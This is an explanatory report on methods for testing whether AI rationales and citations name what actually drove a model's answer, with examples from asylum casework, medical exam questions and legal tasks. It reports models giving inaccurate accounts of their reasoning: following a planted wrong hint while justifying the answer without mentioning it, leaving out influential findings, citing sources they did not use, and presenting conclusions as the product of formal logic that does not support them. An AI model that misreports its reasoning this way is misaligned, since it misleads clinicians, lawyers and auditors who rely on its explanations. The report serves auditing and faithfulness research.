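They also suggest replacing the summary with an index that lists, for example, the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can miss a paragraph too, but it would send the caseworker back to the applicant's own words, and each entry would be easy to check.

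Applicants might find omissions sooner than any auditor, because they know what they said. The barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see what it produces. They add that UK data protection law gives people the right to obtain their personal data and have errors corrected. The law makes an exemption where using those rights would harm immigration control, but the barristers could not see how it would apply to the summaries.

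The government has not accepted this. Norris told Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Home Office does not give asylum claimants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. Applicants may therefore have no reason to ask for a summary, because nobody has told them that one exists.

Software may also come to draft some of the caseworker's reasons. In *Asylum*, Norris (December 2025) listed an "asylum letter writing assistant" among the tools the department was developing. If that assistant drafts the grounds for refusal, software will have prepared both the interview account that the caseworker reads and the first version of the reasons that a tribunal reads on appeal.

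## How can one test whether a rationale names what drove the output?

The reviews and court cases described above compared written reasons with rules, files and other records. With software, researchers can check more directly by running the same case again with one thing changed. Three tests do this by removing a factor, inserting one, or swapping one for another. A fourth test examines the model's internal state while it generates its reasons.

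### Removing a factor that the rationale names

The simplest test is to remove the factors that the rationale names, one at a time. If the answer stays the same without a factor, that suggests the system did not use it.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned this procedure into a score. A model answers a medical exam question and lists the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers remove each concept from the question in turn and calculate

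causal faithfulness score = (named concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (concepts named).

In their worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model predicts a low level of parathyroid hormone and names five concepts in its rationale. Its answer changes when the heart defect is removed, but not when the facial features are. The researchers count three of the five concepts as drivers, which gives a score of 0.6. But two of those three are "DiGeorge syndrome", a diagnosis the model inferred, and "hypoparathyroidism", which is practically the answer. Their summary of the case mentions neither, so it is unclear what they deleted. An auditor would need to separate findings in the input from the model's conclusions, because only the findings can be removed from the input.

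A changed answer shows that the recommendation depended on the factor in this case, given the rest of the input. It does not show how the model used the factor. Bolla and colleagues warn that deleting a term can make the remaining text less coherent, which might itself change the answer. The test also cannot find drivers that the rationale does not name, such as the old emergency note in the opioid case.

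### Planting a cue and looking for it in the rationale

A tester can look for unnamed drivers by adding a cue to the input, such as a remark that a senior colleague favours one diagnosis, and running the case with and without it. If the answer moves towards the cue and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has omitted something that influenced the answer. The acknowledgement rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the cue, is most informative when it counts only cases where the answer moved towards the cue, since a rationale need not mention a cue that changed nothing.

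In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that forecasts news events from retrieved articles. They added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in its reasoning trace on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12 (2.5%).

The same model's traces seemed to reveal less about what drove its forecasts when the researchers removed genuine articles one at a time. In 460 cases the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the trace changed no more than it would have by chance. This result is not directly comparable with the one for the planted article, because it rests on the similarity of whole texts and could miss a change to the one sentence that named the article. Still, a model whose traces mention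 a conspicuous planted article may not mention ordinary influential ones as reliably.

A document's mention in a rationale proves little by itself, because a model might mention every document it receives. In a variant of the test, researchers plant passages to check whether a system cites text that it did not need for its answer.

### Swapping one source or authority for another

A swap replaces one document or legal authority with another. In the opioid case, an auditor could replace the old emergency note with a neutral one of the same date and length. The model would still receive five extracts, so a shorter input could not explain a change in the advice.

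Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied swaps to legal tasks. In one, they asked a model whether the facts of a human rights case violated Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life), then whether the same facts violated Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). A model that gives the same verdict both times may be ignoring the article, but the correct answer to both questions may also be no. They therefore repeated the test on cases where the correct answers differed, so that a model following the law had to change its verdict.

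In another of their swaps, the model reads an excerpt from a US judgment with the holding of a cited case masked, and picks the right holding from five. The researchers replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. If the model's choice changes, the name affected it, though perhaps only because the model recognised a famous case. The choice usually stayed the same, but the precedent may still have mattered. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the surrounding excerpt may already contain the information the model would have got from the name.

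### Reading the answer before the rationale is finished

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each point in a text. At the end of every sentence in the reasoning trace, Sadhu and colleagues passed the hidden state through the model's output layer to get the probability of each possible answer, such as yes or no. For the human rights cases, they had to count violation-related words among the most likely next words instead. They treated an answer as readable if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next-highest answer. The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which the readable answer never changes.

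If the commitment step comes before the trace first names an authority, the written mention came too late to shape the answer. The reverse order is much weaker evidence that the mention did shape it. In the human rights cases, no model committed to an answer before naming the article, but the prompt had told the models to name it, and they usually did so in their first sentence. The first measurement came at the end of that sentence, so it could hardly have detected an earlier commitment.

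An early answer also does not show that the stated reason is false, because the article was in the prompt from the start and could have influenced the answer before the model wrote about it. The same applies to a method that requires less computation, which Sarfati and colleagues used on a larger forecasting model. They made the model answer without a reasoning trace, and on 67% of test questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The retrieved articles were still in its input, so the immediate answer could rest on the same evidence it discussed when it did produce a trace.

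Decoding therefore shows when an answer forms but not what causes it. To find a cause inside the model, researchers have to change its internal state as well as read it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes an experiment on features, which are patterns in the hidden states that correspond to concepts. Removing the features common to the model's prediction and its reasoning lowered the probability of the answer. Keeping only those features restored it almost exactly, and the researchers compared this with keeping random features. Such experiments require access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a hosted model normally lacks.

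### Two notes that each suffice

A low causal faithfulness score may mean that the rationale named irrelevant factors, or that it named several factors, each of which was enough on its own to produce the answer.

Suppose a patient's file contains two notes, A and B, that record the same finding. The model's support for a diagnosis, on some numerical scale, depends on which notes it receives:

| Notes in the input | Support for the diagnosis |
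|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |

Removing note A alone from the full file leaves the support at 2, and so does removing note B alone. A rationale that names both notes therefore scores 0 out of 2, the same as if the model had ignored them. But removing both notes lowers the support from 2 to 0, so both drove the output and the rationale was right to name them.

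The interaction term measures what two items do together beyond their separate effects:

support with both − support with A − support with B + support with neither = 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2.

If the notes had been independent, their effects would have added up to 4 and the interaction would have been zero. The value of −2 means that the second note added nothing to the first. The interaction would also have been zero if the model had ignored both notes, but all four levels of support would then have been equal, which distinguishes this case from independent notes.

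A positive interaction has the opposite effect on a removal test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a credit model that raises an applicant's risk by 4 only if she has both a short credit history and high use of her credit limit. Removing either factor eliminates the entire increase, so a test that removes one factor at a time assigns the full 4 to each.

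They also show that tests can disagree because a rationale may make either of two claims: that the answer needed the named factors, or that those factors were enough to produce it. An auditor tests the first claim by removing all the named factors together, and the second by removing everything else. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A rationale that names only note A passes the second test but fails the first, because B keeps the support at 2 when A is removed. It is incomplete by the definition of faithfulness used here, since B was also a driver. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar example of two pathways inside a model, and concludes that without further tests the accurate report is that either pathway suffices.

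Duplicates are common in retrieved material. A search engine selects texts that match the same query, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that such texts tend to overlap in content. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested the effect of hiding passages, using 157 facts from long documents. For 41–56% of the items tested, hiding one passage left the answer unchanged, but hiding every copy of the fact changed it. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing two supporting texts together did far more damage than removing either one alone. Medical records probably have the same problem, because clinicians often copy earlier notes into later ones. An auditor can reduce this problem by grouping extracts with the same content and deleting each group as a unit.

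### An audit of findings in combination

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) systematically tested combinations of findings with five open-weight models, all small by current standards: Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-4B, BioMistral-7B and Med42-8B. They took 500 cases with structured symptoms and history from DDXPlus, and 200 cases each from CupCase and MedCase in the style of published case reports.

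The researchers selected eight findings from each DDXPlus case and six from each of the others. They then showed the model every possible combination of those findings, 256 for each DDXPlus case, with a fixed list of candidate diagnoses. The model had to reply with the letter of one diagnosis. The researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability it gave to each letter, and from these they calculated a margin:

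v_d(T) = s_T(d) − the highest s_T(c) among the other diagnoses c.

Here T is the set of findings shown and s_T(d) is the log-probability of diagnosis d. A positive margin means the model gives d a higher log-probability than any rival diagnosis. The margin is more sensitive than a count of changed answers. When the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from one case, Qwen's margin for that disease fell by 9.50, but the disease remained the top diagnosis. In BioMistral, a smaller fall of 6.13 changed the top diagnosis.

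The interaction for a set of findings S is

I_d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_d(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of findings in each set. For two findings this is the calculation used for notes A and B. For three, it isolates the effect that appears only when all three are present, after subtracting the effects of single findings and pairs.

Every subset T lies within S, so the formula measures an interaction with the other selected findings hidden. An interaction found this way may not matter in the full case. For example, details of skin rashes interacted with abdominal pain in the scores for inguinal hernia, which makes no clinical sense. But removing the skin details from a full case raised the margin for hernia and left its rank unchanged.

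A strong interaction can be valid. Evidence of pneumonia should reduce a model's support for asthma, and a second symptom of the same illness may add little evidence beyond the first. Liao and colleagues therefore had five medical reviewers judge 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus. The reviewers did not know which model had produced an interaction or how the software had classified it. All five agreed on 77% of the items before they discussed their differences. In their final judgments, 111 interactions were valid, 8 were questionable and 11 were invalid or shortcut-like.

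All 11 came from the 20 items that the software flagged because an absent or negated finding increased support for a diagnosis. In some, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently made asthma or allergic sinusitis more likely. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious items, so 11 out of 130 is not an estimate of how often these models misuse evidence.

They also calculated how much a cheaper search would have found:

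| Largest combination examined | Input combinations per case | Interaction strength retained | Invalid items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single findings | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Pairs | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Triples | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The last row is a reference point. It cannot show that triples are enough, because the reviewers' sample came from the output of the third-order search, which was therefore bound to find all 11. The sampling also affects the comparison with single findings, because a list of single effects cannot contain an interaction among three findings. The table does show that an auditor who tests one finding at a time could miss every problem of this kind.

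In the opioid case, testing every combination of five extracts would take 32 inputs. With 20 extracts, it would take more than a million, but testing only combinations of three or fewer would take 1,351.

The models in the study answered with only a letter and gave no reasons, so the results show which findings affected the diagnosis but not whether a model would have named them in a rationale. An auditor could use the same method to identify the drivers first, then check whether the logged rationale names them.

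### Repeated runs, paraphrases and an unedited baseline

A model may give different answers to the same input, because many systems choose each word partly at random. Bolla and colleagues asked each of their six models every question ten times. Agreement between runs averaged 96% for MedGemma and 73% for OpenBioLLM. If OpenBioLLM changes its answer after one deletion from the input, the deletion may not have caused the change.

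Running each version of the input several times helps distinguish the effect of the change from chance variation. If the system in the opioid case advises against the drug in all ten runs with the old note and in one of ten without it, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts were six and five, the auditor would learn almost nothing about whether the note affected the recommendation.

The unedited version needs to be run again alongside the edited ones, because comparing a new run with an older stored answer would mix the effect of the deletion with any change in the model or software since then. Sarfati and colleagues ran their original prompts through the same process as the edited ones and averaged three forecasts for each. They also compared the unedited traces with one another to see how much the reasoning varied by chance, and counted only changes larger than that variation.

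Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows how much the answer depends on wording. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 in this way, Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 13.8% of cases, compared with 31.0% when they swapped the article. Part of the swap's effect may therefore come from sensitivity to wording. OpenBioLLM was more sensitive to wording. Paraphrases of the medical questions changed its answer about half the time.

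A control can also be misleading. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing, and Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 51.7% of cases, more often than with a real article. This rate doesn't measure noise alone, because half the sampled cases involved a genuine violation, and a model that found a violation of Article 8 would be right to find none of a meaningless provision.

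The result also depends on how the tester hides a finding. Liao and colleagues compared deleting a finding with marking it "not specified". BioMistral produced 1.38 suspicious interactions per case with deletion but only 0.15 with marking, while Qwen's figure changed little, from 2.38 to 2.17. Most of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence thus depended on how the researchers edited the file. When they kept only the suspicious interactions that persisted across changes in wording, diagnosis order and hiding method, the number fell from 300 to 120, and the share that reviewers judged invalid rose from 55% to 80%.

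## When a system names a clinical finding or a legal authority, did it drive the answer?

In most removal and swap tests on medical and legal questions, a language model's answer often stayed the same after researchers removed or replaced one finding or authority it had given as its reason. This is limited evidence that the rationale was unfaithful, because a sound diagnosis can survive the loss of one finding, and two legal provisions can properly lead to the same verdict. Tests in which the answer did change, or should have, provide better evidence.

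### Removing a named finding usually left the answer unchanged

Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, list three to five key factors and choose one answer. Deleting the named concepts one at a time changed the answer for only 23.3% of them.

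| Model | Correct answers | Agreement between repeated runs | Named concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 96% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% |

The last column averages 25%, slightly above the overall figure, and the paper does not explain why. The two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, fall within the range of the others, so medical training made no obvious difference.

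Correct answers depended on a smaller share of the named concepts (21.2%) than incorrect ones did (39.8%). All six models showed a gap in this direction, though OpenBioLLM's was small enough to be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues think that models often reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then give plausible clinical reasons for it. They compare this to a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in an elderly patient usually means delirium, and who would do well in exams but miss a case that depended on a subtle heart tracing.

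Bolla and colleagues also found that, on average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the distinct concepts on their two lists. They conclude that agreement between models is poor corroboration. However, each model's own lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14% between runs. They don't describe any step for matching different terms, such as "cleft palate" and "congenital dysmorphic features", so some of the disagreement may be differences in wording. Either way, an auditor who finds a list of key factors in a log should expect a second run to produce a different list, even with the same answer.

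### Shortcuts, or plenty of evidence?

Easy questions may contain more evidence than the answer needs. Suppose five findings each add 2 points to a model's support for a diagnosis, for a total of 10. If the closest rival diagnosis has 5 points, deleting any one finding still leaves the first diagnosis ahead by 8 to 5, so the rationale scores 0 out of 5 on the removal test. If the rival has 9 points, deleting any one finding changes the answer, and the rationale scores 5 out of 5, even though the model used the findings in the same way.

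On this account, removal scores should be low when the model is right, when it gives the same answer on every run, and when the question is easy. Bolla and colleagues found all three. Scores in every model fell as agreement between runs rose. MiniMax scored 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions.

The shortcut account predicts the same pattern, so deleting one concept at a time cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Deleting all the named concepts together would be more informative. The answer should change if it rested on plentiful named evidence and stay the same if it rested on something else in the question. Bolla and colleagues list this test as future work and acknowledge that their deletions may leave redundant cues in place. Even in this test, a model might have memorized some of the questions during training, because MedQA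 has been public since 2021.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) includes the same caveat about removing steps from a chain of thought. It adds that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient, at most 1/k of the steps should prove necessary. A score of 23.3% would allow up to four routes. This bound is loose because, in any single case, two sufficient routes are enough to bring the score to zero. An average of 23.3% more likely mixes questions where no single concept mattered with others where several did.

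Answers can also change by chance, and Bolla and colleagues describe no correction for this. If the deletion runs were as random as the repeated runs, OpenBioLLM would have changed its answer at least 27% of the time with nothing deleted, and its score was 28%. MedGemma rarely changed its answer in the repeated runs, so chance can't explain much of its 23% score. Models probably change their answers more often on questions they get wrong, which would raise the scores for incorrect answers whether or not the named concepts mattered.

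The prompt may also have lowered the scores. A model that must list several factors will do so even if one finding determines the diagnosis. If it lists five, the best possible score for that question is 20%.

The study therefore gives an auditor good reason not to assume that a recommendation depended on every finding it names. The models did not necessarily ignore the other 77%, since some of those findings may have affected the recommendations in combination.

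### Measuring the findings that the explanation left out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoided some of these problems. They took 30 MedQA questions that described a patient and had a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question, whether or not an explanation had named them. For each concept, GPT-4o then rewrote the question to hide that concept's value. The researchers collected 50 responses to every version and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. This change can be large even if the most common answer stays the same, and averaging over many responses reduces the effect of chance.

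For each concept, they also counted how often the explanations implied that it had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the concepts' effects. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap heavily (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking means little. To check the method, Matton and colleagues also scored the models on five non-medical questions with obvious answers. In one, the models read which of two people had stayed in the driver's seat and had to identify who had stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on this set, so the method gives high scores when a single fact determines the answer and the explanation cites it.

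Medical findings are rarely independent of each other. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, because the system can still reach the same answer from one after the other is removed. This redundancy may have lowered the medical scores too.

Redundant evidence can hide a finding's effect, but it cannot explain one of the paper's cases, in which the effect was visible. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals, and the question is which long-term treatment is best. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, so in this report's terms it was used but unnamed. At least 96% of the explanations cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or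 less.

This example is a single question, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote the text. The omitted finding may also have been a good reason for the answer, since a patient's mental state could reasonably affect a choice between therapy sessions and admission to a psychiatric ward. But a doctor reading the explanation would not have known to consider whether Claude gave it the right weight.

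### Three commercial models and a planted answer

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Removing a step's quotation changed the answer for about 10% of the steps.

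The researchers' sample prompt shows how redundancy can produce such a low figure. It describes a baby boy with silver hair, pale skin, unusual white blood cells and "recurrent bacterial infections". They blacked out that last phrase, but the model could still read in the next sentence that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so it lost almost no information.

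Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", and they take this as a sign of unfaithful rationales. But their claim compares rates from groups of very different sizes. Removing steps spoiled 5% of ChatGPT's right answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones. Since ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, it lost between four and five right answers and gained between two and three. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. For Claude, the main text reports a fall of one percentage point, while an appendix table reports eight. The rates of loss and gain support the larger figure.

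The hint test is much harder to explain away. The researchers added a line to the question that gave a letter as the correct answer, and in one version that letter was wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

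Adding the hint changed most of the answers, so it was not redundant with the other evidence. ChatGPT and Gemini then justified the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it just as often when it didn't mention it. When the hint was correct, none of the three systems acknowledged it in any of the 100 cases, though most of those answers would have been right without it.

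The acknowledgement rates are probably somewhat too low. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and checked a sample by hand. The search would have missed explanations that referred to the hint in other words. They also scored only the two to four sentences of reasoning that the prompt requested. The models might have mentioned the hint in any reasoning trace they generated first, but the companies do not return that text.

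A model could also treat a line giving the correct answer as an instruction, which would make it less surprising that the model follows it but wouldn't make the explanation any more faithful. A doctor who typed her own suspicion into a case might get it back with clinical reasons attached and take it for an independent opinion. The researchers tested only explicit hints, so they didn't establish whether a suspicion influences the model as much as a flat statement of the answer.

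One kind of influence had little effect on the models. Before some of the questions, Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, but the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but it had affected almost none of the models' choices.

### What doctors and lay readers thought of the answers

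In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. They used a scale of 1 to 5 and did not know which model had written each reply.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
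| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the lay raters trusted all three about equally. The lay raters tended to trust Gemini's more accurate replies more, with a correlation of 0.47, but their trust in ChatGPT's and Claude's replies had almost no correlation with accuracy. They found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. The panels were small and their members agreed only moderately, so these patterns are tentative.

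The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study judged whether each reply was logical, accurate, complete and safe, so their ratings measure correctness and plausibility. Afolabi and colleagues describe the ratings as measures of faithfulness, but nobody tested what had driven the replies.

### Legal models named the authority they were told to name

Sadhu and colleagues ran their swaps on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually using 30 cases for each model and pair of authorities. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs.

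That figure is weak evidence of how they reached their verdicts, because the prompt required them to name an authority and already contained its name. Any mention of the authority counted toward the figure.

The swaps are more revealing. In the table, each range runs from the least to the most responsive model.

| Cases | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed | Verdict changed where the correct answers differed |
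|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the Convention | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area, such as criminal procedure | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US precedents (the CaseHOLD dataset) | Name of the cited case | 0–21.7% | Not applicable |

The CaseHOLD figures are the lowest. They suggest that when a rationale cites a precedent by name, the answer usually did not depend on that name. They are not evidence that the answer was badly founded, because the correct holding stays the same when only the precedent's name changes.

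For the Supreme Court opinions, the swapped item was a topic, not really a legal authority. The model had to say whether an opinion was mainly about criminal procedure, and then whether it was mainly about economic activity. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that a topic fits the word "authority" only loosely.

### How often should the verdict have changed?

The contract cases show why the overall rates are hard to interpret. The models had to say whether an agreement contained a term about notice when the law compels disclosure, and then whether it contained a ban on solicitation. In 18 of the 30 cases, the agreement contained both terms or neither, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in only the other 12 cases, or 40%. The tested models changed theirs in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases, so on that figure alone they look slightly more responsive to the contract than a perfect model.

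Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in 8 of the 12 cases where it should have, and in 5 of the 18 where it should not have. The obligation in the question clearly had some influence on the verdict, but did not reliably determine it.

The last column of the table covers only cases where the two correct answers differed, so a perfect model would score 100% and random guessing would score 50%. Most of the results for the human rights cases are close to 50%. Llama-3-8B scored 21.4% because it usually gave the same verdict under both articles, so one of the two had to be wrong.

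Some of this shortfall may be ordinary legal error. A model can consider the right article and misapply it, and the swap test would count that against it. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would change its verdict in only 68% of these cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Accuracy on the original question about Article 8 ranged from 48% to 89%. The samples are also small, with at most 12 contracts per model in the last column. Paraphrasing alone changed 14% to 23% of the human rights verdicts, which adds some noise.

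The restricted cases did require a change. The models kept naming the correct article, but in about half of these cases their verdict did not respond to it.

The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 40.0% of the human rights cases, which is within the range of the smaller models, so size did not solve the problem. But it responded most to the change of subject in the Supreme Court opinions, at 76.7%. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed its verdict in 33.3% of the human rights cases. The researchers had to reconstruct this model from partly published files, so its results may not match the original's.

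A reader also could not have identified the responsive models from their rationales. In the Supreme Court task, Qwen3-14B always named the subject area again after its answer had become readable in its hidden states, yet it changed its verdict least often, at 30.0%. Llama-3.3-70B named the area again after that point in only 10% of cases and changed its verdict most often. A lawyer who compared the two models' rationales would probably have thought Qwen3-14B was more responsive to the question.

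### A formal proof with a different answer

Larger models can also present reasoning that does not produce their answer. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a contract clause logically implied a given statement. Each model translated the clause and the statement into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then gave an answer. The model also gave its own answer after being told to reason from the same formulas.

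Claude answered 83.0% of cases correctly, while the solver, working from Claude's formulas, answered 74.5% correctly. Claude must therefore have departed from what its formulas implied in at least 8.5% of cases, which often improved its answer. All five models sometimes reported a conclusion as the result of the formal reasoning when the solver reached a different one, which the researchers call "scope laundering".

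An auditor who has the formulas can easily test this kind of rationale by running the solver and checking whether its answer matches the one in the log. A developer could also use the solver's answer as the recommendation, so that the stored formulas produced it. With Claude's formulas, this would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and a lawyer would still need to check that the formulas meant the same as the contract.

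### Deleting a finding and swapping a law are different tests

These percentages don't show that legal rationales are more faithful than clinical ones, because the two studies ran different tests. Bolla and colleagues deleted one of several reasons for an answer that usually remained correct, so leaving the answer unchanged was often appropriate. Sadhu and colleagues asked a new question about the same facts. The correct answer was sometimes different, and in those cases giving the same answer to both questions was always a mistake.

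Legal records make the stricter test possible. The European Court of Human Rights rules on each article separately, so researchers can look up the correct answer to both questions. No such record exists for a patient whose test result a researcher has altered. Matton and colleagues deleted clinical findings instead of replacing them because they could not easily say whether changing a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 should make any difference.

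Clinicians could fill this gap by writing pairs of cases that differ in one decisive finding and need different answers. A patient with chest pain might have raised troponin in one version and normal troponin in the other, with the other details chosen so that the right decision depends on troponin. If a model's rationales gave troponin as the reason in both versions but its recommendation stayed the same, redundant evidence could not explain the unchanged recommendation.

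### From exam questions to products

None of the four studies on medical questions and swapped authorities tested a product in use. An exam question is a few sentences long and has one best answer among five. A patient's file may run to hundreds of pages, with copied notes, contradictions and missing results, and the doctor usually wants a recommendation rather than a choice from a list. Sadhu and colleagues supplied the legal authority, whereas a lawyer's research tool may have to find it among thousands. An authority that the system chose itself might influence its answer more or less than one it was given.

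The choice of models also limits these findings. The legal swaps used open-weight models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Afolabi and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but only those available in 2025. A vendor may also add instructions, a search step, or a second model that checks the answer, and any of these could change both the recommendation and the reasons displayed with it.

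It is hard to predict whether a product would score higher or lower on a removal test. Patient files often repeat findings many times, which would lower the score even if the product used the evidence properly. But doctors and lawyers are more likely to want advice on borderline cases, where a single finding or provision can change the answer, and this would tend to raise the score.

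## Does citing a retrieved source show that it was used?

A system can cite a source it did not use. Opening the cited record shows a reader whether it supports the sentence, but not whether it influenced the sentence. In one experiment, researchers copied four words into a passage on a different topic, and the model then cited that passage while giving the same answer as before.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

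Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one of those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, even if the model didn't use the passage to produce it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and correctly cites a retrieved passage that says so. The model almost certainly learned this fact in training, and it might have given the same answer without the passage and attached the citation because the passage agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A reader can't detect it from the answer, because the text would be the same if the model had relied on the passage.

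The third condition concerns the sentence, not the recommendation. In the opioid case, the system may well have taken the sentence "imaging shows no fracture" from the imaging report, which would make the citation faithful. But it might have given the same advice without the report. An auditor who established all three conditions would know where a sentence came from, but would need a further test to know whether the report drove the recommendation.

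The definition also excludes a citation to a record that influenced a sentence but doesn't support it. An auditor would still want to see that citation, because the record affected the output.

### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and find sources for it later. In the simplest design, the model answers from what it learned in training, and a search step then looks for documents that match the answer, so those documents cannot have influenced it.

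In another design, the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a second, independent search then adds the citations. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both designs unfaithful by design. This is slightly too strong for the second design, since the later search might return a document the model did use. But that would happen by chance, because the search matches texts and has no access to how the model produced the answer.

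The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 18% of the methods that rely on external evidence look for it after generating the answer. This is a share of published methods, not of products used in hospitals or law firms. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources during writing with citing them afterwards and found a trade-off between how many statements had citations and how many citations were correct. Neither measure shows whether a cited source influenced the answer.

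An auditor can ask the vendor when the system adds its citations. Citations added after the answer is written are no evidence of what the model used, and the auditor doesn't need an experiment to establish that. If the model writes the citations as part of its answer, they may reflect what it used, but that needs testing.

### How the planting test works

The planting test checks whether copied words are enough to attract a citation:

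1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited sentence and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again. The passage it originally cited is still in the input, unchanged.
4. The tester checks whether the same sentence now cites the altered passage.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a Batman cartoon's plot summary, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

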